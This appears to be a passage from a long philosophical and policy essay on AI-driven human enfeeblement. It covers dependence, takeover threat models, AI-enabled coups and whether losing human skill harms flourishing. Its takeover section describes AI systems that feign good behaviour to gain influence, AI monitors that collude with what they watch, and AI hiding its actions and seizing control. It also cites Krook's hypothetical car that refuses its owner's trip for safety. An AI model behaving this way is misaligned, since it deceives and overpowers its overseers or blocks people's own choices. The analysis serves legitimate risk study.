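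Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines would make better ones. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. He thought the decisions that kept society running would eventually be too complex for people to make intelligently, leaving the machines in effective control. By then people would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". In this account, skill loss, disempowerment and dependence each deepen the next, even though no one makes a choice that looks foolish at the time.

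The word "suicide" fits a sudden and total switch-off better than a planned one, because people who choose the date can learn to run things by hand first. If a country needed three years to train people to run its water supply, it could keep the AI running until they were ready and then switch it off without interrupting the supply. It could also switch off AI one function at a time. Or it could replace a faulty AI with a better one, since even a society that depends completely on AI may not depend on any particular AI.

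Some kinds of dependence would remain even with careful planning. Roughly half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, and no amount of training would let farmers feed everyone without it or a substitute. If AI-run farms and factories came to support a population much larger than people could support without AI, giving up AI altogether would kill many people, however gradually it was done. The same would be true if every available AI had the same flaw and nobody knew how to build one without it.

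A more ordinary danger is that people keep putting the change off. Scientists noticed the problem with fossil fuels decades ago, engineers know many of the alternatives, and governments have the power to act. The transition is still slow, largely because it is expensive and each country would like the others to go first. People could put off reducing their dependence on AI for the same reasons. But while solar panels have become cheaper during the delay, managing without AI would probably become more expensive every year as the remaining experts retired.

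A planned withdrawal also takes years, during which the AI would have to keep working normally and its owners would have to allow the change. If the AI or its owners could resist by force, knowing how to run the water supply would not be enough for people to take back control of it.

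## Would a weakened humanity be easier to overpower?

The takeover argument is about an AI, or a group of people using AI, that seizes control and keeps it. It has four premises:

1. Some AI or human group tries to seize control.
2. Human resistance or refusal would otherwise have stopped it.
3. Enfeeblement removes that obstacle.
4. Nothing else, such as other AI systems, takes the obstacle's place.

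Most writing about AI takeover focuses on the first premise and contains little about human skill. The second premise matters more for enfeeblement, because losing skills makes no difference if AI would have overpowered people who still had them.

### An AI that behaves until people cannot recover

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known account of how human dependence on AI could help cause a takeover. In it, developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence, and these would also perform well, because systems that do good work are given more responsibility. Developers could try to favour systems that seem well behaved, but seeming well behaved would then be the best way to gain influence.

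For a while, such systems do useful work and earn money for their owners. A few fail badly, and people correct them. Christiano points out that if people are good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would alarm them into doing more.

The turning point comes when people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Before then, a system that misbehaved would lose its influence, but afterwards it could gain more from such a failure than from cooperating. Christiano expects the failure to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would first become impossible. This resembles the correlated failure in the fragility argument, except that powerful systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them.

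People could also lose control without any breakdown. As armies and bureaucracies automate, leaders might give an order and find that the machines do not carry it out. Any response would depend on the same machines. One commenter on the post objects that readers tend to picture this as peaceful. The commenter argues that by then every army that mattered would consist of robots, so people could not win a fight even if united.

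Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people. People may keep the right to overrule AI systems, the means to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how each of these would fail.

If Christiano is right about the turning point, the ability to recover also works as a deterrent. A city that can run its water supply by hand is safer from accidents, and an AI would gain less by causing a breakdown there. In Christiano's account, though, people would be unable to run their economy mostly because they had never learned how the new one worked, not because they had forgotten old skills. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes AI systems that think quickly, exist in large numbers and have been trained on far more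 data about their fields than any person has seen. Today, people who put an AI to work often have to understand the field fairly well, but AI may take over that job too.

Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. People who expect such systems usually argue that influence helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Several researchers have tried to support this idea with mathematical theorems, but Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* argues that the theorems fail to establish the version the argument needs. Christiano also sees some reason for hope, because training changes a system gradually, and the system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to.

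### Would skilled people lose too?

One objection is that a sufficiently superior AI would defeat anyone, weakened or not. A chess grandmaster loses to a modern program almost as surely as a beginner does, so lack of practice hardly explains the grandmaster's defeat. The table gives invented probabilities that an attempted takeover succeeds.

| The AI | Against a capable population | Against a weakened population | Added by enfeeblement |
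| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Middling | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Far superior | 95% | 97% | 2 points |

The objection is correct about the far superior AI. But human ability decides many contests against the middling one, so losing that ability makes a large difference.

There are reasons to think such a middle range exists. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that an AI could outperform the best individual people and still be no match for the best organisations, which would have good technology, including other AI. An AI well below that level could also cause trouble. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that fairly limited systems could be hard to control if people used them widely enough or connected them to important decisions.

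The takeover argument depends heavily on how long AI stays in the middle range. People can lose some accuracy at a task within months, but a profession takes decades to lose everyone who learned the work without AI. If AI went from weak to far superior in two years, most of those people would still be working, and the left-hand column of percentages would apply throughout. Christiano similarly says that very fast progress makes widespread AI deployment less likely. Enfeeblement therefore matters most to the takeover argument if AI spends many years good enough to replace people but not good enough to defeat them while they are still capable. That is possible, but slow progress would also give people more time to notice the problem. Dependence could grow faster than skill loss, because a company can replace a department in a year.

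### How the odds affect whether an AI tries

The table assumes that the AI always tries to overpower humanity. But Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, argues that whether an AI would try depends on its chance of success, how much it would gain, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it kept cooperating. It may also have inhibitions about the steps involved, such as lying.

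Leaving out the inhibitions, let $W$ be the value to the AI of winning, $F$ the value of failing and $C$ the value of cooperating. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is higher than

$$p^* = \frac{C - F}{W - F}$$

If winning is worth 100, failing 0 and cooperating 30, this threshold is 30%. The middling AI would not challenge a capable population, where its chance of winning is 20%, but it would challenge a weakened one, where its chance is 60%. Enfeeblement then raises the risk from 0 to 60%, instead of from 20% to 60%, because human competence had deterred the AI from trying. The weak AI never tries, and the far superior one tries in both cases.

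Carlsmith calls a takeover "easy" if it would very probably succeed, since the AI can then almost ignore what would happen if it failed. Much of the older literature was written on the assumption that takeover would be easy in this sense, which may be why it contains little about deterrence. Deterrence works only if the AI judges its chances reasonably well, and an overconfident AI might attempt a takeover anyway. People can also raise the odds of success an AI would need before attempting a takeover without becoming more skilled themselves, for example by giving AI systems goals that cooperation satisfies better.

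### An AI that still needs people

An AI that still needed people would gain less by defeating them. A 2025 study of extinction risk by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raises this point. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The team concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult, but not impossible.

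Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to acquire that objective, gain control of the physical systems that could achieve it, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. They concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail.

The fourth requirement is less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. An AI that needed technicians could still rule them, since human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. In a discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, one participant argues that an AI already in control could make people work for it and would have no need to hurry. If so, the need for human maintenance might only delay extinction.

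An AI's need for human workers would still give people some leverage before a takeover, because technicians who keep the power on can threaten to stop. Skill loss would be a sign that this leverage had gone, but probably not the cause. If machines did all the maintenance, the AI would not need human technicians, even if they kept their skills by practising every weekend. Carlsmith's 2022 report similarly notes that an AI could control automated factories and power grids much more easily than ones that need human workers.

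Robots would make human labour less necessary. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) compare robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI. They recommend making robots more specialised and banning especially dangerous combinations of abilities. A robot that can only clean floors is little use to an attacker, even if its owner has lost the skill to clean them. Societies could therefore make takeover harder without preserving every human skill, though Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that these limits could have an economic cost.

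### Other AI systems as defenders

Defensive AI systems might help people resist. Suppose, as in the table, that a capable population stops 80% of a middling AI's takeover attempts and a weakened one stops 40%. If defensive AI systems stop 90% of the attempts that get past people, the chance of a successful takeover falls from 20% to 2% with a capable population and from 60% to 6% with a weakened one. Enfeeblement then adds 4 percentage points to the risk instead of 40.

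But the defending AI systems could share the attacker's flaw. If they do nothing in half of all attempts, the chance of success rises to 11% without enfeeblement and 33% with it, a difference of 22 points. Human skill is therefore most valuable as protection against failures that AI systems have in common.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay describes two ways in which defenders could fail. They might collude, as when an AI that monitors another approves behaviour it recognises as dangerous. Or they might turn against people independently, as when one company's AI stops obeying, people ask a rival company's AI for help, and that one stops obeying too. Collusion would require AI systems with different goals to agree on how to share power after a takeover. Independent failures would have to happen close together, or people could deal with one before the next began.

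Similar training methods make it more plausible that AI systems share a flaw, even when rival companies build them. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that once AI can outthink people, people will have to automate the systems that catch misbehaviour, and training could make those systems seek influence as well. Carlsmith thinks humanity might avoid a single dominant AI, but only with a lot of help from other powerful AI systems. People would then be vulnerable if enough of those systems turned against them.

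### When a few people use AI to seize power

A takeover could begin with a president, a general or the head of an AI company whose AI systems do exactly what they are told, so it doesn't require a misaligned AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this possibility, and Davidson discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). People who stage coups have needed cooperation from much of the rest of society, which Davidson illustrates with Ghana, but AI could replace the people whose cooperation they need.

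Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920 shows how much refusal can achieve. Rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, and army commanders declined to fire on them. But many officials refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped most of the city's services. Kapp gave up after four days. The strikers succeeded because Kapp could not replace them. If machines had run the ministries, the bank and the power stations, the same people could have refused with no effect.

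Suppose a coup needs ten groups to cooperate, such as army units and government departments, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

If obedient AI replaces eight of the groups, only two can still refuse, and the chance rises to $0.8^2 = 64\%$. Real soldiers often watch what other units do before choosing a side, so their decisions would not be independent. But the example shows that people can lose their power to refuse without losing any skill.

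This version of the takeover argument therefore depends mainly on disempowerment. Skill loss could make the coup harder to reverse, because a later government that wanted to bring back human soldiers and officials might find few people who could do the work. The shortage might also discourage leaders from trying to replace the machines.

AI could also make coups harder if it refused illegal orders more reliably than people do. A human soldier may obey an illegal order because someone threatens their family, but that threat wouldn't work on a machine. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, whether openly or secretly, and they want developers to train AI not to help with coups. Whether replacing soldiers with AI makes a coup easier therefore depends on whom the AI obeys and whether anyone outside the group attempting the coup can check.

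The two versions could also occur together. A commenter on a forum post about the paper *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself, and the plotters would already have removed the people who could protect them from it when they removed those who might refuse orders.

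### The soldiers who took Egypt

In medieval Egypt, rulers lost power to enslaved soldiers they had bought for their loyalty. These soldiers were called Mamluks, which means "owned". According to *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay that compares them to AI, in the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs began importing young foreigners and training them as soldiers because tribal allies were good at conquest but unreliable once there was an empire to govern.

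By the 1240s, Egypt's sultan, al-Salih Ayyub, relied heavily on mamluk regiments. He died in November 1249, during a French crusade, and the mamluks helped defeat the invaders the following spring. His son and successor, Turanshah, began giving important posts to his own followers. On 2 May 1250, mamluks killed him. They made Shajar al-Durr, al-Salih's widow, the new sultan, and a mamluk commander replaced her within three months. The state they founded lasted until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

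Al-Nasir Yusuf, who ruled in Syria and was related to Turanshah, marched on Egypt to reverse the takeover, but he lost a battle early in 1251 after some of his own mamluks changed sides. His army was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of soldier. AI defenders might similarly share an attacker's flaw.

Turanshah's family fell because it depended on men it could not control, not because it had forgotten how to fight, so the comparison doesn't support the claim about skill. The family still had experienced commanders, and ordinary Egyptians had seldom served as soldiers even before the mamluks.

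The mamluks also had human limits that an AI might not have. They needed taxes from Egyptian farmers and a steady supply of new recruits, they grew old, and they fought among themselves. For most Egyptians, one ruling elite replaced another. But an AI might be easier to control in some ways. Its developers can test it in thousands of simulated situations before giving it any power, which no sultan could do with a recruit. The mamluks also had an ordinary human motive, since Turanshah threatened their careers and possibly their lives. Anyone arguing that an AI would take over has to show, among other things, that it would have a comparable motive.

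### Which skills would resistance need?

Most of the skill loss that researchers have measured would make little difference to a takeover, because resisting one requires a smaller set of abilities. A population whose teenagers are worse at maths or whose doctors find fewer polyps is not obviously easier to overpower.

| What people would have to do | Who would do it | Would ordinary deskilling affect it? |
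| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that an AI or its users are gathering power | Security engineers, auditors, investigators | Yes, if they rely on AI to check AI |
| Disconnect the systems involved | Network and data-centre technicians | Yes, if AI takes over their work |
| Keep food, water and power available meanwhile | Operators of essential services | Yes, if they can no longer work by hand |
| Refuse orders together | Soldiers, officials, other workers | Probably not much, but they must still have the jobs |
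| Fight | Armed forces | Mainly if armies automate |

The closest existing evidence is the debugging gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial. But the participants were learners, so the trial can't show that experienced security engineers are getting worse.

Even people who had kept all their skills might struggle to notice a takeover in time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments have no common framework for analysing such incidents and no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection relies largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently during tests. Better training would help only if people also had access to the systems and the authority to act.

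Poor judgement might matter more widely. Vermeer's team found that an AI would need to persuade people to help it, and people who are used to following AI advice might be easier to persuade. This is plausible, but people who accept good advice about routine work may still refuse to help with a coup. Nobody has tested how far the habit of following AI advice extends beyond such work.

The number of specialists needed may be small. If a country of 50 million needed 5,000 of them, that would be one person in 10,000, and a government could afford to pay that many people to keep practicing their skills. It would also have to keep some of them in positions where they could disconnect a system without needing the system's permission.

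Skilled people would also matter after an attack, even a failed one. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn that if robots had taken over much of the work of repairing infrastructure, the trained workers needed to fix the damage might be scarce. The attack would also have destroyed people's trust in robots, and restoring it would take a massive effort to find out what had gone wrong. Until then, a country could have millions of working robots that it didn't dare to use and too few people to do the repairs without them.

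## Is losing human capability a catastrophe even if AI works well?

Suppose that AI never breaks down, never leads people into a serious mistake and never helps anyone seize power. It grows the food, treats the sick and drafts the laws, and people live long, comfortable lives in which they rarely do anything difficult. According to the flourishing argument, this could still be a catastrophe. The argument has five premises:

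1. Exercising skill, judgement and self-government is part of a good life, not only a means to one.
2. When people delegate an activity to AI, they stop doing it, and don't merely stop needing to.
3. The loss is broad and lasting.
4. What people gain from AI does not outweigh it.
5. The loss is large enough to count as existential.

Premise 1 is a claim about value, so experiments can show whether people agree with it but not whether it is true. Premise 2 fails whenever people keep doing something they no longer need to do. For example, someone who can get good bread from an automated bakery may still bake on Sundays. The trials of doctors, programmers and pupils are mainly relevant to premise 3, but they measure much narrower losses than the argument needs, since a doctor who has become worse at finding polyps without AI still exercises judgement all day.

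### What makes a life go well?

Philosophers disagree about premise 1 because they disagree about well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it. According to hedonism, only pleasure makes a life better and only pain makes it worse, so skill matters only if people enjoy using it or suffer without it, and they might. The psychologists Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) paged workers at random moments and found them in situations that demanded a lot of skill far more often at work than in their free time. The workers generally felt better in those situations, yet at work they were more likely to wish they were doing something else. A hedonist could therefore worry that people will hand over to AI work that makes them happier than they realise. But if AI made them just as happy in another way, the hedonist would have no further objection.

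The desire-satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. On this view, a carpenter who wants to build his own house loses something if a machine builds it for him, but a neighbour who only wants a roof loses nothing. A whole society's loss of capability could therefore stop counting as a loss within a generation if its children grew up with no wish to do things themselves.

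Perfectionism gives the flourishing argument its clearest support. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, describes perfectionist theories as based on virtue and the "excellent exercise of our characteristic human capacities".

The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends such a theory in his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006), arguing that difficult activities are good in themselves. People call something an achievement largely because it was hard to do, which is why tying a shoelace doesn't usually count as one.

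Hurka offers a deliberately artificial way to measure this. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose someone builds a house in two stages, each of which requires two smaller tasks. The four tasks are worth 1 each, the two stages 3 each and the house 7, for a total of 17. Someone who asks a machine for the same house achieves one goal, worth 1.

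Delegation does not always reduce achievement this much. A person who directs a hundred AI agents through an ambitious project may do more planning than the builder did, much as a film director plans a film without operating the camera. On Hurka's view, the large loss comes when people delegate the planning too.

The capabilities approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen developed, focuses on what people are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting has the option to eat, unlike someone who is starving. Similarly, a person who can cook but lets a machine do it has kept an option that a person who never learned lacks. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes planning one's own life, play, and taking part in political choices. She distinguishes the abilities people have developed, which skill loss removes, from the circumstances that let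 them use those abilities, which disempowerment removes.

| Theory | Have contented people in the care of AI lost something? |
| --- | --- |
| Hedonism | No, if they are as happy as they would otherwise have been |
| Desire satisfaction | Only if they still want to do things themselves |
| Perfectionism | Yes, unless they exercise their abilities in other ways |
| Capabilities approach | Yes, if they can't plan their lives or take part in politics, but probably not if they have only lost job skills |

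### Would people choose the machine?

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from *The Experience Machine*, a passage in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a device that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. One reason he gave was that people want to do certain things, "and not just have the experience of doing them". Another was that they want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind.

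Life with excellent AI would differ from life in the tank because the food, cures and friends would be real. Nozick's later "result machine" is a closer comparison. *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* explains that it would also produce the appropriate results in the world. Nozick thought people would still refuse it, because they want to live their lives themselves instead of having a machine do it for them.

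The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's offer mainly because they are attached to the life they already have. He asked students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. Only 13% did when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people simply preferred reality, far more should have chosen the life in Monaco. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that aversion to risk may play a part.

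These results are suggestive but weak. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, points out that the prison version had only 24 participants and that De Brigard never tested Nozick's own scenario. When Weijers tested it, 66 of 79 people chose reality. De Brigard's version also reverses the bias instead of removing it, because life in the machine is now the familiar option. About half of the students would abandon everything they knew for an unknown reality, which suggests that reality mattered to many of them.

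Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all the stranger's most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine, and about 55% of participants said he should choose the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality.

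The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* faults Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more important limit is that when happiness is equal, even a slight preference for reality would decide the choice. The experiments suggest that many people value contact with reality but would give it up for enough happiness, which is a problem for premise 4. We also learn little from them about the result machine, where reality is intact and only the doing is missing.

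Status quo bias could also affect how people judge delegation. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed testing for this bias by considering a change in the opposite direction. If handing more tasks to machines would make life worse, would giving up washing machines and calculators make it better? Anyone who says no has to explain why people today happen to do about the right amount for themselves. Perhaps the kind of task matters more than the amount. Washing clothes by hand took a lot of time but exercised little judgement, whereas bringing up a child exercises a lot of it.

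### A guardian for everyone

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) compares a future under very capable AI to a conservatorship, in which a court decides that someone can't manage their own affairs and appoints a guardian to decide for them. Krook assumes that the AI would act in humanity's best interests and make better decisions than people could. People would then have to choose between running their own lives badly and letting the AI run them well. As they let the AI decide, they would lose the ability to decide for themselves, which would strengthen the case for keeping the AI as guardian.

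Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, who lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her schedule and even whether she could marry, although she was well enough to perform complicated shows on world tours. She told the judge in 2021 that she wanted her life back. Her case shows how painful losing control of one's life can be, but she was unhappy and objected to how her guardian treated her. The flourishing argument concerns people who are content and whose guardian serves them well.

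Krook tries to account for people who are happy without autonomy by comparing them to the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Krook replies that nobody in captivity can be truly happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This rebuts the defenders of slavery, whose claim was false. But it doesn't show that losing autonomy would harm somebody who really was happy, because Krook denies that such a person could exist.

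Krook mentions a better reason only briefly, which is that a free person is not subject to another's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. People in the care of AI would be in this position if they could not dismiss it, but if they could, they would be more like patients who follow a trusted doctor's advice.

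Krook expects the difference between advice and control to disappear. Waymo's self-driving cars have 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to insurance data, and Krook imagines a car that refuses, for safety, to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. But that car would be serving its owner badly if the friendship was worth the small risk. The larger scenario has a similar tension, because Krook holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. If that is right, an AI acting in people's best interests would leave many decisions to them, including some they would get wrong.

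### Losing the capacity to care

A different account of what people would lose comes from Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. Stuart Russell's original worry was that people would lose the knowledge needed to run their civilisation. Rousse thinks the greater danger is that things would stop mattering to them. Caring, in this sense, is a set of skills that people have to practise, and Rousse describes four:

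- Receptivity is the capacity to be moved by something unexpected, as when people fall in love. An app that presents a menu of suitable partners leaves less room for it.
- Linguistic articulation means turning a vague feeling that something is wrong into words that other people can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organise against treatment that they had struggled to describe.
- Commitment under uncertainty means staking oneself on a person or project without a guarantee that it will work out.
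- Conscientious coordination is the work of making requests, keeping promises and repairing trust when somebody fails to keep one.

AI could take over the practice of each. If an assistant drafts every difficult letter, its user may never work out what they wanted to say. If two people's assistants handle all their dealings with each other, neither person has to apologise for a broken promise. Rousse proposes that designers ask whether a system helps people do this work or does it for them.

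Rousse's account, if true, would strengthen premise 4. People usually suppose that those who no longer have to work would have more time for family, music or whatever else they love. That extra time would be worth much less to them if they lost the capacity to love such things.

The paper is a work of philosophy and offers no measurements, and there are reasons to doubt that care is so fragile. Rich families have employed secretaries, matchmakers and nannies for centuries without obviously ceasing to care. A parent whose AI assistant handles the tax return may have more patience with a tired child. AI companions come closer to replacing relationships themselves, and the evidence on them is mixed. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's scientific panel on AI finds that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human company does, but that systems designed to keep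 people talking can encourage overreliance. Neither finding shows whether people become worse at caring for one another over the years.

### A life of games

People who need difficulty can create it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything anyone could need, and argued that its inhabitants would spend their lives playing games. He defined a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand but accepts a rule against it, because otherwise there would be no golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, but someone in Suits's utopia who owned a machine and chose to harvest by hand would be.

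This directly challenges premise 2, because machines would end the need for skill but leave people free to exercise it. Hurka agrees that games can be very good. Their difficulty makes them valuable, and people who play for love of that difficulty add a second good, which is loving something for what makes it valuable. But he considers games a lesser good than equally difficult work with a valuable result. People in Suits's utopia could perform every step of a medical treatment, but pressing a button would cure the patients anyway, so nobody would have the distinctive good of saving a life. Hurka still thinks such a world might be better on balance than one where people have to do useful work.

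Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, argues that designers would create the games Suits had in mind to draw out abilities that ordinary life never uses, rather than just to imitate old jobs. Chess, for example, draws out a skill that nobody needed before chess existed. Yorke acknowledges that people may not know enough about human capacities, or about game design, to do this reliably. Difficulty also varies from person to person, so a utopia would need an enormous variety of games. Players who could have any wish granted would also have to agree not to use wishes to make a game easier, for example by wishing for longer arms before a basketball match.

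Declining skill would matter even less if John Tasioulas is right. In his half of *Games and the Good*, he argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement, and that beginners can play as happily as experts. But games are a poor substitute for self-government. Citizens could hold excellent debates in a mock parliament, but they would not be governing themselves if AI made the actual laws.

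John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) accepts part of the flourishing argument but still welcomes the end of work. Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, argues that paid work is bad for many people and hard to reform. But he worries that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world, for instance when machines make scientific discoveries. He considers two responses to this problem. People could merge with technology to keep up with the machines, or they could turn to games and other pursuits where little is at stake outside the activity itself. He prefers the second, which he calls the virtual utopia, though it needn't involve computers.

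Work also provides more than income and achievement. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists routine, esteem, community and interdependence among the benefits of work, and stress, danger and lost time among its drawbacks. A chess club can offer routine and community, but it may not make people feel needed.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "solved world" in which machines take over people's jobs and also remove the practical reasons for much of what they do in their free time. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge in their heads. Bostrom still thinks much of value could remain, including pleasure, rich experience, activities that people do for their own sake, and purposes they set themselves or one another. Some purposes also require a particular person. If a man promises his dying father that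 he will tend the family grave himself, a robot can't keep the promise for him. This is a good answer to the complaint that everything would be a game, but people would still have fewer ways to be useful than they have now.

### What happened to chess

People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by December 2022 the website Chess.com had 100 million members. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves made since 1950 in the board game Go and found that players' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly because they tried more new ideas. But the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to a program in 2016, retired three years later and said that even the top human player could no longer be the best.

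People still play chess even though computers play it better, which refutes the claim that people exercise difficult skills only when they need to. But chess is weaker evidence about how many skills would survive. People had always played it mainly for its own sake, so machines took away little of the reason to play. People do long division to get the answer, and few adults did it for fun once they had calculators. Most job skills are probably somewhere between the two, like horse riding, which survived the car but only as a minority's pastime.

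According to the US government's time-use survey, Americans spend about half of their free time watching television, which is not very encouraging. But many of them are tired from work, and people with decades of free time and a patient AI teacher might choose differently.

### Who may object to a life of ease?

If people could keep their skills but freely chose not to, stopping them for their own good would be paternalistic and an odd way to defend self-government. John Stuart Mill, whom Krook quotes on the need for human nature to grow like a tree, also held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. This is a strong objection to bans and compulsory labour, but it doesn't show that giving up their skills is a good choice, since people can freely choose things that are bad for them.

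Societies can also act on the flourishing argument without coercing adults. Governments could pay for music schools and workshops, as they already pay for libraries. People could tell their AI in advance to give them hints instead of answers. Rousse cites the writer Brian Christian's observation that good carers often act against someone's immediate wishes for the sake of their long-term good. An AI that did this on its own initiative would start to resemble Krook's guardian, but much less so if people had asked it to and could change their minds.

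Free choice is a weaker defence when other people bear the consequences. Parents who choose ease may raise children who never learn what they could have done, even though the children did not choose this. This is one reason most societies require children to go to school. Competition can also push people into delegating more to AI than they want. If every lawyer would like to write her own arguments but would lose clients by doing so, a rule requiring some unaided work would give the lawyers what they want, though it might leave their clients worse off.

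The harder problem is that people may come to want only what they have. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen cites a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although the widows were generally more deprived. The widows had apparently learned to expect little, so their lack of complaint was poor evidence that they were well.

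People who had grown up in the care of AI might be content for the same reason. Their contentment would then be weak evidence of whether they had lost anything. The desire-satisfaction theory would be misleading here unless its defenders counted only the desires people would have if they knew the alternatives. Mill suggested asking those who have tried both ways of life. But it takes years of practice to find out what it is like to play the violin well, and after a few generations there might be nobody left who could compare the two.

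Critics could accuse almost anyone of adaptation, though. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes points out that many disabled people are satisfied with their lives, and that outsiders who dismiss this as adaptation may only be expressing a prejudice. People who love hard work may have adapted too, since for most of history people had no choice but to work hard. A critic can't show that a preference is suspect just by showing that it suits the person's circumstances. It would help to know whether the person had real alternatives, and whether people who tried them tended to change their minds.

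### Is the loss large enough?

Some writers call such a loss "existential" without meaning that it would destroy humanity's future. The 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* uses the word in a "philosophical rather than apocalyptic" sense. It predicts that people will lose some of their capacity for judgement, chance discovery and critical thinking, and that humanity will survive but live a poorer life. One can accept this prediction and still reject premise 5.

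Greaves's test for existential catastrophe gives a way to check. Suppose that people could have had a future with both excellent AI and their own abilities. Let $w$ be the share of that future's value that depends on people exercising their abilities, and let $p$ be the chance that they lose this share permanently. If everything else stays the same and extinction is worth nothing, the loss is existential when

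$$p\,w > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is Greaves's threshold of 90% or 50%. If exercising abilities accounts for 30% of the value, even a certain and permanent loss falls well short. If it accounts for 60%, a certain loss passes the lower threshold but not the higher one, and a loss with an 80% chance of being permanent, at 48%, just misses both.

Better AI makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a good life today is worth 100 units, with 60 from exercising abilities and 40 from health, comfort and everything else. If AI raises the 40 to 100, people who kept their abilities would have 160 units, and people who lost them would have 100. The second group would be as well off as people are today but would have lost 37.5% of what they could have had. That is a terrible waste, but it is below both thresholds. The share lost would be larger if AI also gave people better ways to use their abilities,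 because they would then have more to lose.

These sums assume that one good can make up for another. Kraut (2024) discusses a puzzle for this assumption. An oyster-like creature feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives for an extremely long time. If its life is worth 1 unit a year and an excellent human life is worth 100 units a year for 85 years, the creature's life is worth more in total after 8,500 years. People who find this absurd may also doubt that any amount of comfort could compensate humanity for a life without skill or judgement.

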